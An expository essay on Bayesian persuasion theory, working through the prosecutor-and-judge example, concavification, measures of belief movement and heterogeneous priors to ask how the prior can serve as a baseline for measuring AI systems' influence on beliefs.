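# The prior as a baseline for measuring influence on beliefs: what Bayesian persuasion models show and miss about AI systems

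## How Bayesian persuasion models influence on beliefs

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economic theory that describes how one party, the sender, can change the decisions of another, the receiver, purely by controlling what information she gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form. The receiver is an ideal reasoner who knows that the sender has an agenda, knows how he selects the information, and revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. The sender can still influence her a good deal, and the model puts an exact limit on how much.

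To say that an article or a chatbot changed someone's mind is to compare what she believes now with what she would have believed otherwise. Experimenters usually use a control group for this comparison. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports belief change as odds ratios relative to participants who saw static cards and didn't talk to an AI. A simpler option is to use whatever the person believed beforehand. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to this option as a standard for harm because people change without anyone manipulating them, and because many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. The alternative it discusses is to estimate "natural shifts", meaning how the person would have changed without the system. This requires deciding what "without the system" means, such as a random feed, a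 competitor's feed or no platform.

In Bayesian persuasion, the baseline is the receiver's prior, which is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possibilities before any message from the sender. This is the "beforehand" option again. It works in the model because the sender's message is the only thing that happens to the receiver, so what she believed before the message is also what she would have believed without it.

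### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's running example is a criminal trial. The unknown state is whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The judge (the receiver) and the prosecutor (the sender) share a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts only if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. Her default action, the one she takes on the prior alone, is to acquit. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whatever the truth is.

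The prosecutor controls the investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness, and the law then requires him to report the full outcome truthfully. Formally, he picks a signaling rule, which gives the probability of each possible message in each state. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole rule a "signal".) He needn't know the state himself. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that a prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty but can still set up a process whose results depend on it.

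The best rule for this prosecutor has two messages, *g* (pointing to guilt) and *i* (pointing to innocence). The rule always sends *g* if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it sends *i* with probability 4/7 and *g* with probability 3/7.

On hearing a message, the judge forms a posterior, her new probabilities, by Bayes' rule. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, $\pi(m|\omega)$ for the probability of message $m$ in that state, and $\mu_m(\omega)$ for the posterior. Then

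$$\mu_m(\omega) = \frac{\pi(m|\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(m|\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

After *g*, the posterior probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. After *i*, it is 0, because guilty defendants never produce *i*.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation returns *g* for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. Half of these 60 are guilty, so the judge finds conviction just as good as acquittal. The model assumes she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor, so she convicts all 60. The investigation returns *i* for the other 40, and she acquits them knowing that they are innocent. The table compares this investigation with one that reveals nothing and one that reveals everything.

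| Investigation | Judge's possible beliefs in guilt | Average belief | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.3 always | 0.3 | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 0 (70% of cases) or 1 (30%) | 0.3 | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best rule | 0 (40% of cases) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.3 | 60% | 70% |

So the judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She makes no mistake in doing so, because given message *g*, acquitting would be right exactly as often as convicting.

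The sender's gain from persuasion is his expected payoff under the rule minus what he would get if the receiver learned nothing. In this example the gain is 0.6, compared with 0.3 under full disclosure. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, describes the same comparison as an experiment in which hearing a message is the treatment and receiving no new information is the control. A message persuades if the receiver does more of what the sender wants than she would have done in the control condition. In the settings that *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) considers, partial disclosure also often persuades better than full disclosure or silence.

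The last column of the table is worth a look too. The prosecutor has changed what the judge does in 60 cases out of 100, and her verdicts are just as often right as if he had stayed at home. She can't end up worse off on average, because she could always ignore the message and acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow draw a diagnostic from this: if persuasion systematically harms receivers in some real setting, that is a hint that they are not fully rational. (The 30 innocent people whom she convicts are certainly worse off, but they are not players in the model.)

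### The one restriction on what a sender can do to beliefs

The average belief is 0.3 in every row of the table, and no investigation could have made it anything else. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. If message $m$ arrives with overall probability $\tau_m$, then

$$\sum_m \tau_m\, \mu_m = \mu_0$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, $\tau_m\,\mu_m(\omega) = \pi(m|\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$, where both sides are the probability that the state is $\omega$ and the message is $m$. Summed over all messages, the left side is the average posterior and the right side is $\mu_0(\omega)$, because some message always arrives and so the probabilities $\pi(m|\omega)$ sum to 1 in each state. Little gives the intuition that if the receiver expected her belief to be higher, on average, after hearing the sender, she should already have raised it. A message that makes her more confident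 of guilt must therefore have a counterpart that makes her less confident.

The more surprising half of the result is that nothing else constrains the sender. Take any collection of posteriors, with any probabilities, that averages to the prior. Some signaling rule produces it, and one can write the rule down:

$$\pi(m|\omega) = \frac{\mu_m(\omega)\,\tau_m}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

These numbers sum to 1 across messages because the posteriors average to the prior, so they form a valid signaling rule, and applying Bayes' rule to them returns the original posteriors. Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge's posterior probability of guilt to be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The formula gives the probability of sending *g* as 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when he is innocent, which is the rule from the trial. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian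 games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, derives both directions in a few lines under the older name "splitting lemma", since the sender splits the prior into several posteriors. Recent papers such as *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) define a signaling rule directly as a distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior, without using messages.

A prosecutor could therefore leave the judge with a belief of 0.9 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. But he could not sometimes raise her belief to 0.4 or 0.5 without at other times lowering it below 0.3.

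The sender can change how widely a Bayesian receiver's beliefs spread out, but not their average. If a researcher added up the judge's belief changes, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, the total would be zero under every investigation, including the one that raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%. A measure of influence that uses the prior as a baseline therefore has to count the size of each change regardless of direction, or look at actions instead. If a group's average belief does move toward the sender's preferred answer, something in the setting departs from the model.

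### Finding the sender's best rule

Because the sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, they can choose the distribution directly, without considering particular witnesses or forensic tests. The method for choosing it is called concavification, and with two states it can be done by drawing a graph.

1. Plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor this is a step: 0 while the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5, and 1 from 0.5 upward. Call this function $\hat v$.
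2. Pick one belief below the prior and one above it, and join the two points on the graph with a straight line. The height of the line at the prior is the sender's expected payoff from that pair of posteriors, because Bayes plausibility fixes how often each must occur.
3. Look for the pair whose line is highest at the prior. If the lower belief is $l$ and the upper one $h$, and the judge convicts only at $h$, the conviction rate is $(0.3 - l)/(h - l)$. The pair 0 and 1 gives 0.3. The pair 0.2 and 0.5 gives one third. The pair 0 and 0.6 gives 0.5, and the pair 0 and 0.5 gives 0.6, which is the best possible.
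4. Do the same at every other prior. The highest reachable points trace out the smallest concave function that never falls below $\hat v$, known as its concave closure, $V$. For the prosecutor, $V$ is a straight line rising from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, and it is flat at 1 after that.

The gain from persuasion is the gap $V(\mu_0) - \hat v(\mu_0)$. At a prior of 0.3 it is 0.6 − 0.

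Step 3 also shows why the best rule leaves the judge exactly indifferent when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits. The prosecutor gains nothing by raising her belief in guilt above 0.5, since she already convicts at that point, or by leaving her with some suspicion of a defendant she will acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for much more general problems.

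The standard solution assumes that an indifferent judge breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor. This assumption hardly matters in the trial, because the prosecutor could aim for a posterior of 0.51 and still get a conviction rate of about 59%. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that with finitely many states and actions the assumption is harmless as long as every action that is ever optimal for the receiver is, at some belief, her only optimal action. They also give an example where it matters. The judge can now impose either life in prison or the death penalty and regards the two as equivalent, while the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. With a prior of 0.25, the standard solution is worth 0.5 to him if she breaks ties in his favor and −0.5 if she breaks them against him. In the second case, he does best to reveal nothing.

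A sender does not always gain from persuasion. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, the judge would convict by default and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can gain only if there is information he would want to share, meaning that if he held a certain belief, he would rather the receiver knew what he knows than acted on her prior. If there is such information and the receiver prefers her default action by some margin, he always gains. The margin lets him shift her belief slightly in the direction he doesn't want without changing her action, and Bayes plausibility means that an occasional large shift in the direction he wants must balance these small ones. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the margin exists at almost every prior.

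With a continuous range of actions, whether the sender gains from persuasion depends on the curvature of his payoff $\hat v$. If $\hat v$ is concave, he gains nothing from any prior. If it is convex and not a straight line, he always gains and should reveal everything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician who wants to set the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist wants a weighted average of that policy and a fixed pet policy of his own. He should commission a fully revealing study if the best policy gets more than half the weight, and no study if it gets less than half, however extreme his pet policy is. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this fits badly with the common observation that industry-funded studies lean toward the industry. They suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational or that lobbyists can distort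 the results afterwards.

### Where the model came from

The geometry is more than forty years older than the persuasion model. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, developed it in their work on repeated games, in reports that the consultancy Mathematica prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968 and that were collected as a book in 1995. In the simplest of these games, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever the informed player uses that knowledge, their moves reveal some of it. Aumann and Maschler showed that the informed player can split the opponent's beliefs in any way that preserves the average, and that the best long-run payoff is the concave closure of the payoff from revealing nothing.

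Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the two problems share their mathematics because the opening moves of an endlessly repeated game don't affect the long-run average payoff, so they can serve purely as messages. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of sixty years of related theory, credits Aumann and Maschler with the technique and Kamenica and Gentzkow with the version in which a sender commits to a rule.

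Bergemann and Morris then placed persuasion inside a larger field, information design, which allows for many receivers who also care about one another's actions. Bayesian persuasion is the case with one receiver who has no information of her own. They distinguish a literal reading, in which some real party designs the information, from a metaphorical one, in which an analyst imagines a designer to work out the most that any kind of information could do. The metaphorical reading is useful for thinking about influence because it does not require anyone to have optimized anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any alternative communication game, whatever his power to commit, so no prosecutor who faces this judge can achieve a conviction rate above 60%.

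### What makes the prior a well-defined baseline

Without the prosecutor, the judge would have kept her prior belief of 0.3. The baseline is this simple because the model restricts the setting. One restriction is that the sender can change what the receiver believes but not what she values. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems also take part in forming people's preferences, and a baseline made of beliefs would not capture that influence. The model's other assumptions concern the beliefs themselves.

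- Sender and receiver share one prior. If the prosecutor privately put guilt at 0.5 while the judge stayed at 0.3, he would expect message *g* in about 71% of cases and would expect her belief to average about 0.36. From his point of view he would be pushing her upward on average, and from hers he would not.
- The receiver knows the signaling rule, and the sender is committed to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to cases where this is roughly true, such as registered drug trials and a prosecutor's legal duty to disclose evidence that favors the accused. Without commitment the trial result collapses. Little shows that if talk is free and the sender always wants the same thing, he would send whichever message works best regardless of the facts, so a rational receiver would learn nothing from it. (Little also dislikes the name "Bayesian persuasion", because receivers in the rival models are just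 as Bayesian.) Whether an AI system can play this role is a question of its own.
- The receiver follows Bayes' rule. Her posterior then depends only on the prior, the rule and the message, which is what allows an observer to attribute the whole difference between prior and posterior to the information she received. Flattery and fatigue have no way in.
- Attention is free. Bergemann and Morris state this as a zero cost of using information. The receiver takes in every message completely, so information that the sender releases and information that reaches her are the same.
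- She has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow can handle a receiver who learns things privately by recalculating the sender's payoff at each belief, but then the prior is no longer what she would have believed without him. Her own information also reduces his influence. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a firm loses 1 by investing in a bad state and earns 0.55 in a good one, the two being equally likely, and a government wants it to invest regardless. If the firm knows nothing else, the government can get it to invest always in the good state and 55% of the time in the bad one. A private test that is right 60% of the time changes nothing, since the firm would stay out whatever the test showed. More accurate tests shrink what the government can achieve, and a perfect one leaves it no influence at all.
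- The list of states is fixed, and each state has a prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule works by multiplying the prior, so a state that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a possibility that is missing from the list has no probability to move. The judge can become more or less sure that the defendant is guilty. She cannot come to suspect that there was never a crime, unless that was among the states from the beginning.

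## Measuring how far a belief has moved from the prior

A Bayesian judge's belief changes average out to zero, so a researcher has to measure the prosecutor's influence by how widely the posteriors spread around the prior, how often the judge departs from her default action, or how much the prosecutor gains. These measures can rank the same two investigations in opposite orders.

### Distances, changed verdicts and the sender's gain

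The simplest measure of spread is mean absolute movement, the average size of the belief change regardless of direction. Under the prosecutor's best rule, message *g* raises the judge's belief in guilt by 0.2 in 60% of cases and message *i* lowers it by 0.3 in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. Mean squared movement squares each change before averaging, which gives large changes extra weight. In this example, it is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06.

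Mutual information, a measure from information theory, is the average amount by which a message reduces the receiver's entropy. The entropy of a belief $p$ in guilt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 bits for someone who is certain and 1 bit for someone who puts the probability of guilt at 50%. The judge starts at 0.88 bits. Message *i* lowers her entropy to 0 and message *g* raises it to 1, so *g* leaves her more uncertain than she was. On average 0.6 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

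The other two measures, the change in the conviction rate and the prosecutor's gain, exclude belief changes that don't affect the verdict. They are equal here, at 0.6, because the prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 for each conviction. In other problems they can differ, since a sender may care more about some changes in behavior than others.

| Measure | Prosecutor's best rule | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
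| Mean change, with direction | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute movement | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mean squared movement | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Probability of conviction (0 on the prior) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prosecutor's gain | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Honest full disclosure influences the judge 1.75 to 3.5 times as much as the strategic investigation does when influence is measured by distance from the prior, but only half as much when it is measured by convictions.

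Distance from the prior measures how much someone learned but not whose purposes the learning served, and a different distance measure would not fix this. Full disclosure always moves the judge's belief to 0 or 1, which is as far apart as posteriors can get, so it scores highest under any measure that increases with spread. A chatbot that directly answers a question the user was unsure about will therefore tend to score higher than one that selects facts to sell the user something.

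Distance also gives too much weight to message *i*, which accounts for 60% of the squared movement and 73% of the mutual information even though the judge would have acquitted without it. Message *g* produces every conviction but moves her belief less.

Counting changed actions avoids both problems, but the researcher has to know which decision the receiver faces and how sure the receiver must be before acting. A belief change that has no effect on that decision may still affect a later one. To use the sender's gain as the measure, the researcher also has to know what the sender wants.

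### Which distances match the value of news

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, ask when a distance between beliefs measures something that a decision maker would care about. They start from a particular decision and define the value of a piece of news that moves a belief from $q$ to $p$ as

$$v(p,q) = E_p[u(a^*(p),\omega)] - E_p[u(a^*(q),\omega)]$$

Here $a^*(q)$ is the best action at belief $q$, and $u$ is the decision maker's payoff. The value is her expected gain, under her new belief, from switching to the action that is best at that belief. If she acts only when her belief is above 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth a lot, but moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because she would have acted anyway.

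They call a measure "valid" if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem, and they prove that validity comes down to three conditions:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero.
- No news has a negative score.
- If two pieces of news arrive one after the other, the expected total does not depend on which comes first.

Squared distance meets all three. It is the value of news to someone who must state a probability and is penalized by the squared error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_\omega p_\omega \log(p_\omega/q_\omega)$, also meets them. It corresponds to a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the person gave to the true state, and its average over messages is the mutual information.

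Absolute distance fails the third condition, as the trial shows. Suppose the judge first sees the result of the prosecutor's investigation and then learns the truth. Her expected absolute movement is 0.24 in the first step and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in the second, for a total of 0.54. If she learns the truth first, the total is 0.42, because the investigation then can't change her belief. With squared distance, the total is 0.21 either way. Frankel and Kamenica show that the same failure occurs with every metric, meaning every distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

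A seller whose fee depends on the absolute distance a belief moves can earn more by releasing the same facts in installments, and the same problem arises when a system is rewarded this way for providing information. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, among payment schemes that never charge the seller and pay nothing for an unchanged belief, only those that pay according to a valid measure avoid rewarding delay.

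A valid measure of how far a belief has moved may not suit a particular decision. The prosecutor's investigation has no value for the judge's decision, because message *i* doesn't change her verdict and message *g* leaves her indifferent between the two verdicts. But an employer who would suspend the defendant unless the probability of guilt were below 20% could use the same investigation, because message *i* would change the employer's decision. Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two states, squared distance is proportional to the value of news for someone equally likely to face any cutoff between 0 and 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1. Squared distance is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the receiver will use her belief for, but a poor one when her decision is known.

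### Movement must pay for itself in certainty

Each valid measure of news has a matching measure of uncertainty, and the expected amount of news always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For squared distance with two states, the matching measure is $p(1-p)$. The judge's uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and averages 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 after the prosecutor's investigation. The fall of 0.06 equals the mean squared movement of the judge's belief.

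Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this equality into a test of whether someone follows Bayes' rule. Write $\pi_t$ for a person's belief at time $t$. Squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty, over one step, simplifies to

$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2 - \left[\pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\right] = (2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

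A Bayesian's expected next belief equals her current one (the martingale property), so the right side averages to zero. This holds at every step and therefore over any number of steps.

Suppose someone watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her belief falls to 0 and stays there, so its squared movement totals 1/16. If the first toss is heads, her belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. Any other way of revealing the answer would give the same average. For the judge, the expected squared movement by the time the full truth is known is 0.21, and the prosecutor's investigation accounts for 29% of it. If the truth eventually comes out, a sender can change when the movement happens but not its expected total.

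The test can be run without knowing what the person saw or what she should have concluded from it. Her beliefs move too much if they swing back and forth without her becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes certain with hardly any movement. One extreme sequence can be enough to reject Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a Bayesian's belief starts at 50% and ends in certainty, its total squared movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Eleven swings between 25% and 75% would exceed that. With more data, they compare average movement with average uncertainty reduction, and a ratio of 1 is consistent with Bayes' rule.

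They applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

- A forecasting study collected 593,218 probability assessments from 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, or 20% too much movement. People with excess movement in the first half of the year tended to have it in the second half too.
- An algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during baseball games had a ratio of 0.931, slightly too little movement.
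- Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.046. After Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise, the two sides were close to equal.

Beliefs can pass the test even when people updated incorrectly or started from the wrong prior. The right side of the equation is zero whenever the current belief is 50%, so the test cannot detect any error in updating from there. It also has almost no power to detect a wrong prior. In simulations where people updated correctly from 0.6 instead of the true 0.5, it rejected their beliefs about as often as it rejected correct ones. The test is designed to detect a tendency to drift back toward 50%. The plain average of belief changes is better at detecting a steady drift toward one answer, which a researcher would expect from a persuader who breaks Bayes plausibility.

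Random errors in reported beliefs also inflate squared movement. Suppose people's reports before and after a message have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors add 0.02 to the mean squared movement, a third of the figure for the prosecutor's whole investigation. So a study that relies on squared movement needs to estimate how much people's answers change when they receive no new information. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that such errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a belief of 50% to explain the forecasters' excess movement, a level they consider implausible.

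The test also requires people to report probabilities. If they report only an estimate, such as next year's expected inflation, any sequence of estimates could be normal for a Bayesian facing some set of possible outcomes. The researcher would also need to know how uncertain people were.

### Whether the judge is better off

The judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time both with no information and under the prosecutor's rule, but her mistakes differ. Out of every 100 defendants, she acquits 30 guilty ones when she has no information and convicts 30 innocent ones under the prosecutor's rule.

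The judge's payoffs treat wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. Robertson, in a paper on loss aversion in this model, objects that people feel a wrongful conviction as the greater loss. Robertson also finds that the prosecutor can still benefit even if the judge is extremely loss-averse, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. In a simple version, a judge who considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal convicts only if her belief in guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best rule then gets about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about 3.3 of those convicted are innocent. Weighted by nine, these mistakes are as bad for her as the 30 wrongful acquittals they replace. She again gains nothing, because the prosecutor always leaves her only just willing to convict.

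Something similar happens in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a firm that decides how customers can try its product. A car dealer might tell some buyers that a car is wrong for them, which makes the others more willing to buy. When the firm chooses the policy that is best for itself, those others are only just willing to buy, and the firm captures all the benefit of the information.

The judge can gain nothing, but she cannot expect to lose either. After each message she picks the best action for her posterior, which must be at least as good, by that posterior, as her default action $a_0$. Averaging over messages gives

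$$\sum_m \tau_m \max_a E_{\mu_m}[u(a,\omega)] \;\ge\; \sum_m \tau_m E_{\mu_m}[u(a_0,\omega)] \;=\; E_{\mu_0}[u(a_0,\omega)]$$

The last step follows from Bayes plausibility. The right side is her expected payoff if she hears nothing, so ignoring the prosecutor is never the better policy.

This result is much older than the persuasion model. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with separate proofs that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates by Bayes' rule on what she learns for certain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies forerunners of Good's 1967 argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

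The guarantee covers only her average result, as calculated from her own prior, so she can still do worse in a particular case. It assumes that she knows the signaling rule, since otherwise she may give a message more weight than it deserves. It also assumes that the information is free. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* says that defenders of the principle usually explain away apparent exceptions as cases where learning was not really free. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that, under the plausible existing theories of how people should decide when their beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability, Good's theorem does not hold for them.

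It also matters that the judge decides alone, because when several people respond to the same information, it can hurt all of them. For example, if everyone learned who was going to fall ill before anyone had bought insurance, nobody could insure against illness.

Some departures from Bayes' rule leave the guarantee intact. Pan, Tambe and colleagues prove this in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) for a receiver who always moves only a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Such a receiver may do better than a perfect Bayesian. If the judge moves only halfway, the prosecutor has to produce a correct posterior of 0.7 to bring her to 0.5. He can do that for only 43% of defendants, and her verdicts are then right 87% of the time. But moving less does not always help, since a judge who never moved at all would be right only 70% of the time.

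### Compared with no information or with full information

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no worse off than she was at the prior, but she still reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts per 100 than she would with full information. Frankel and Kamenica call this gap the "cost of uncertainty", the payoff a decision maker loses by not knowing the state. For the judge it is 0.3 before the investigation and still 0.3 on average afterwards, even though the average entropy of her belief has fallen by about a third.

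The no-information baseline is better for measuring influence. It isolates the sender's effect, and a researcher can establish it by asking the judge what she believes beforehand, without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The full-information baseline requires someone to know the truth, and it makes nearly everyone look harmful. Even a prosecutor who stays silent leaves the judge 30 correct verdicts short of full information. A helpful adviser who doesn't know enough to close that gap also looks harmful, even if the adviser closed part of it.

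The case for the full-information baseline is strongest when the sender controls what the receiver can find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest a less demanding version of this baseline, in which the state is defined as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could run. Full information then means everything the prosecutor could have shown the judge, and any shortfall is his choice. He reports every result truthfully, but he avoids ordering the tests that would clear the 30 innocent defendants she convicts. Comparing her beliefs with the prior cannot show that these tests were left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more evidence after message *g* would improve her expected payoff.

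The fair comparison depends on what the sender owed the receiver. A stranger who volunteers one true fact has probably done enough if the receiver ends up no worse off. A prosecutor has public duties, and a doctor or AI assistant asked for help has at least taken on a task, so leaving the receiver no worse off than she would have been without them is a low standard.

A baseline can also lie between the prior and the truth. Suppose an investigator with no stake in the verdict used a test that conclusively identified 4 in every 11 guilty defendants and found nothing on anyone else. The mean squared movement in the judge's belief would be 0.06, the same as under the prosecutor's rule. She would convict 11% of defendants instead of 60%, all of them guilty, and her verdicts would be right 81% of the time instead of 70%. Comparing the prosecutor with this investigator shows how much his selection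 worsens her verdicts, without blaming him for everything she doesn't know. But someone has to judge what a disinterested investigator could have done with the same means, and that can't be worked out from the prior or the truth.

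## Whose prior counts, and at what moment

In the trial, 0.3 is the probability of guilt that both the judge and the prosecutor assign before the investigation, and it is also the actual share of defendants who are guilty. Outside the model, these three numbers can differ. When they do, the judge's expected change in belief is zero only if it is calculated from her own prior. A person with a different prior, or with accurate court statistics, will expect the judge's belief to move in a particular direction.

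### When sender and receiver disagree from the start

Under the common-prior assumption in economics, everyone starts from the same probabilities, so people can disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, drop this assumption. They point out that Bayes' rule covers how people should process new information but not how they should form a prior, so there is no obvious reason why everyone's prior should match. In their model, the sender and the receiver know that they disagree about the state, but they agree on how likely each message is in each state. Both give every state a nonzero probability.

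Write $\mu^S$ for the sender's beliefs and $\mu^R$ for the receiver's. After any message $m$,

$$\mu^R_m(\omega) = \frac{\mu^S_m(\omega)\, r(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \mu^S_m(\omega')\, r(\omega')}, \qquad r(\omega) = \frac{\mu^R_0(\omega)}{\mu^S_0(\omega)}$$

The receiver's posterior equals the sender's posterior multiplied in each state by the ratio of the receiver's prior to the sender's, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The signaling rule $\pi(m|\omega)$ cancels out because both parties multiply their priors by it. Each posterior of the sender therefore goes with exactly one posterior of the receiver. Disagreement gives the sender no new ways to move beliefs, but it changes how often he expects each outcome.

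Suppose, as before, that the prosecutor puts guilt at 0.5 and the judge at 0.3, and that half of all defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best rule doesn't change, because whether the judge is convinced depends on her prior, not his. After *g*, his own posterior is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7) = 0.7. The ratio of her prior to his is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for guilt and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for innocence, so her posterior is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.42) = 0.5, and she convicts. But *g* now arrives in 71% of cases instead of the 60% she expects.

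| Investigation | Average belief the judge expects | Actual average belief | Convictions | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 50% |
| Prosecutor's best rule | 0.3 | 0.36 | 71% | 79% |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

The judge follows Bayes' rule and the prosecutor reports truthfully, yet her average belief moves in the direction he wants. Full disclosure would move it more than three times as far. A nonzero average shift may therefore mean only that the receiver's prior was wrong and the evidence is correcting it, so the shift alone doesn't prove irrationality or manipulation. The judge benefits from the prosecutor's investigation here because her verdicts are right 79% of the time instead of 50%, though by her own prior she would have expected no improvement.

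### How far an innocent shift can go

Suppose Anne and Bob have different priors and are about to see the same evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that Anne expects the evidence to move Bob's belief, on average, toward her prior but not past it, and that she expects more informative evidence to move it further. Bob expects the same of Anne. Both therefore expect to disagree less afterwards, though each expects the other's belief to move more. With two possible states of the world, this holds for any pair of priors and any signaling rule.

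A researcher who knows the true frequency can use it in place of Anne's prior. The judge's average belief must then fall between 0.3 and 0.5. An average of 0.25 or 0.6 over many cases would need a different explanation, such as the judge misunderstanding how the prosecutor selects evidence.

Researchers studying persuasion more often ask many people about one fact than one person about many defendants, so the "frequency" is 0 or 1. Kartik and colleagues note that, with two states, their theorem is equivalent to a result of Francetich and Kreps that a Bayesian's belief in the truth rises on average, whatever the truth is. Under the prosecutor's rule, for instance, the judge's average belief in guilt is 0.5 when the defendant is guilty and 0.21 when he is innocent. So if many people each have a separate conversation with a chatbot and their average belief in a false claim goes up, wrong priors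 alone can't explain it. (Bad luck could, if they all heard the same message.) This test can't be used for contested political or moral questions, because there is no agreed truth to compare beliefs with.

A shift caused by a wrong prior should also fade with experience. The judge expects 60 *g* messages in 100 cases and gets about 71, more than two standard deviations above what she expected. If she notices, she should conclude that guilt is more common than she thought and raise her prior for the next defendant. A shift that persists over hundreds of similar cases is harder to explain as an honest mistake about the base rate.

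### When disagreement is worth something to the sender

With more than two states, average beliefs can move away from the truth even though the receiver updates correctly. Alonso and Câmara give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the expected benefit. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, for an expected benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, for an expected benefit of 1.7.

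The politician thinks the bureaucrat is far too optimistic and would not want to reveal everything. But a pilot study that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5 still helps the politician. If the benefit is 1.5, the bureaucrat lowers effort to 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat knows it must be 1 or 2, considers 2 much likelier, and raises effort to 1.83. The politician puts the chance of the second result at 90% and expects average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat puts it at 60% and expects an average of 1.7, so the study doesn't look slanted to the bureaucrat.

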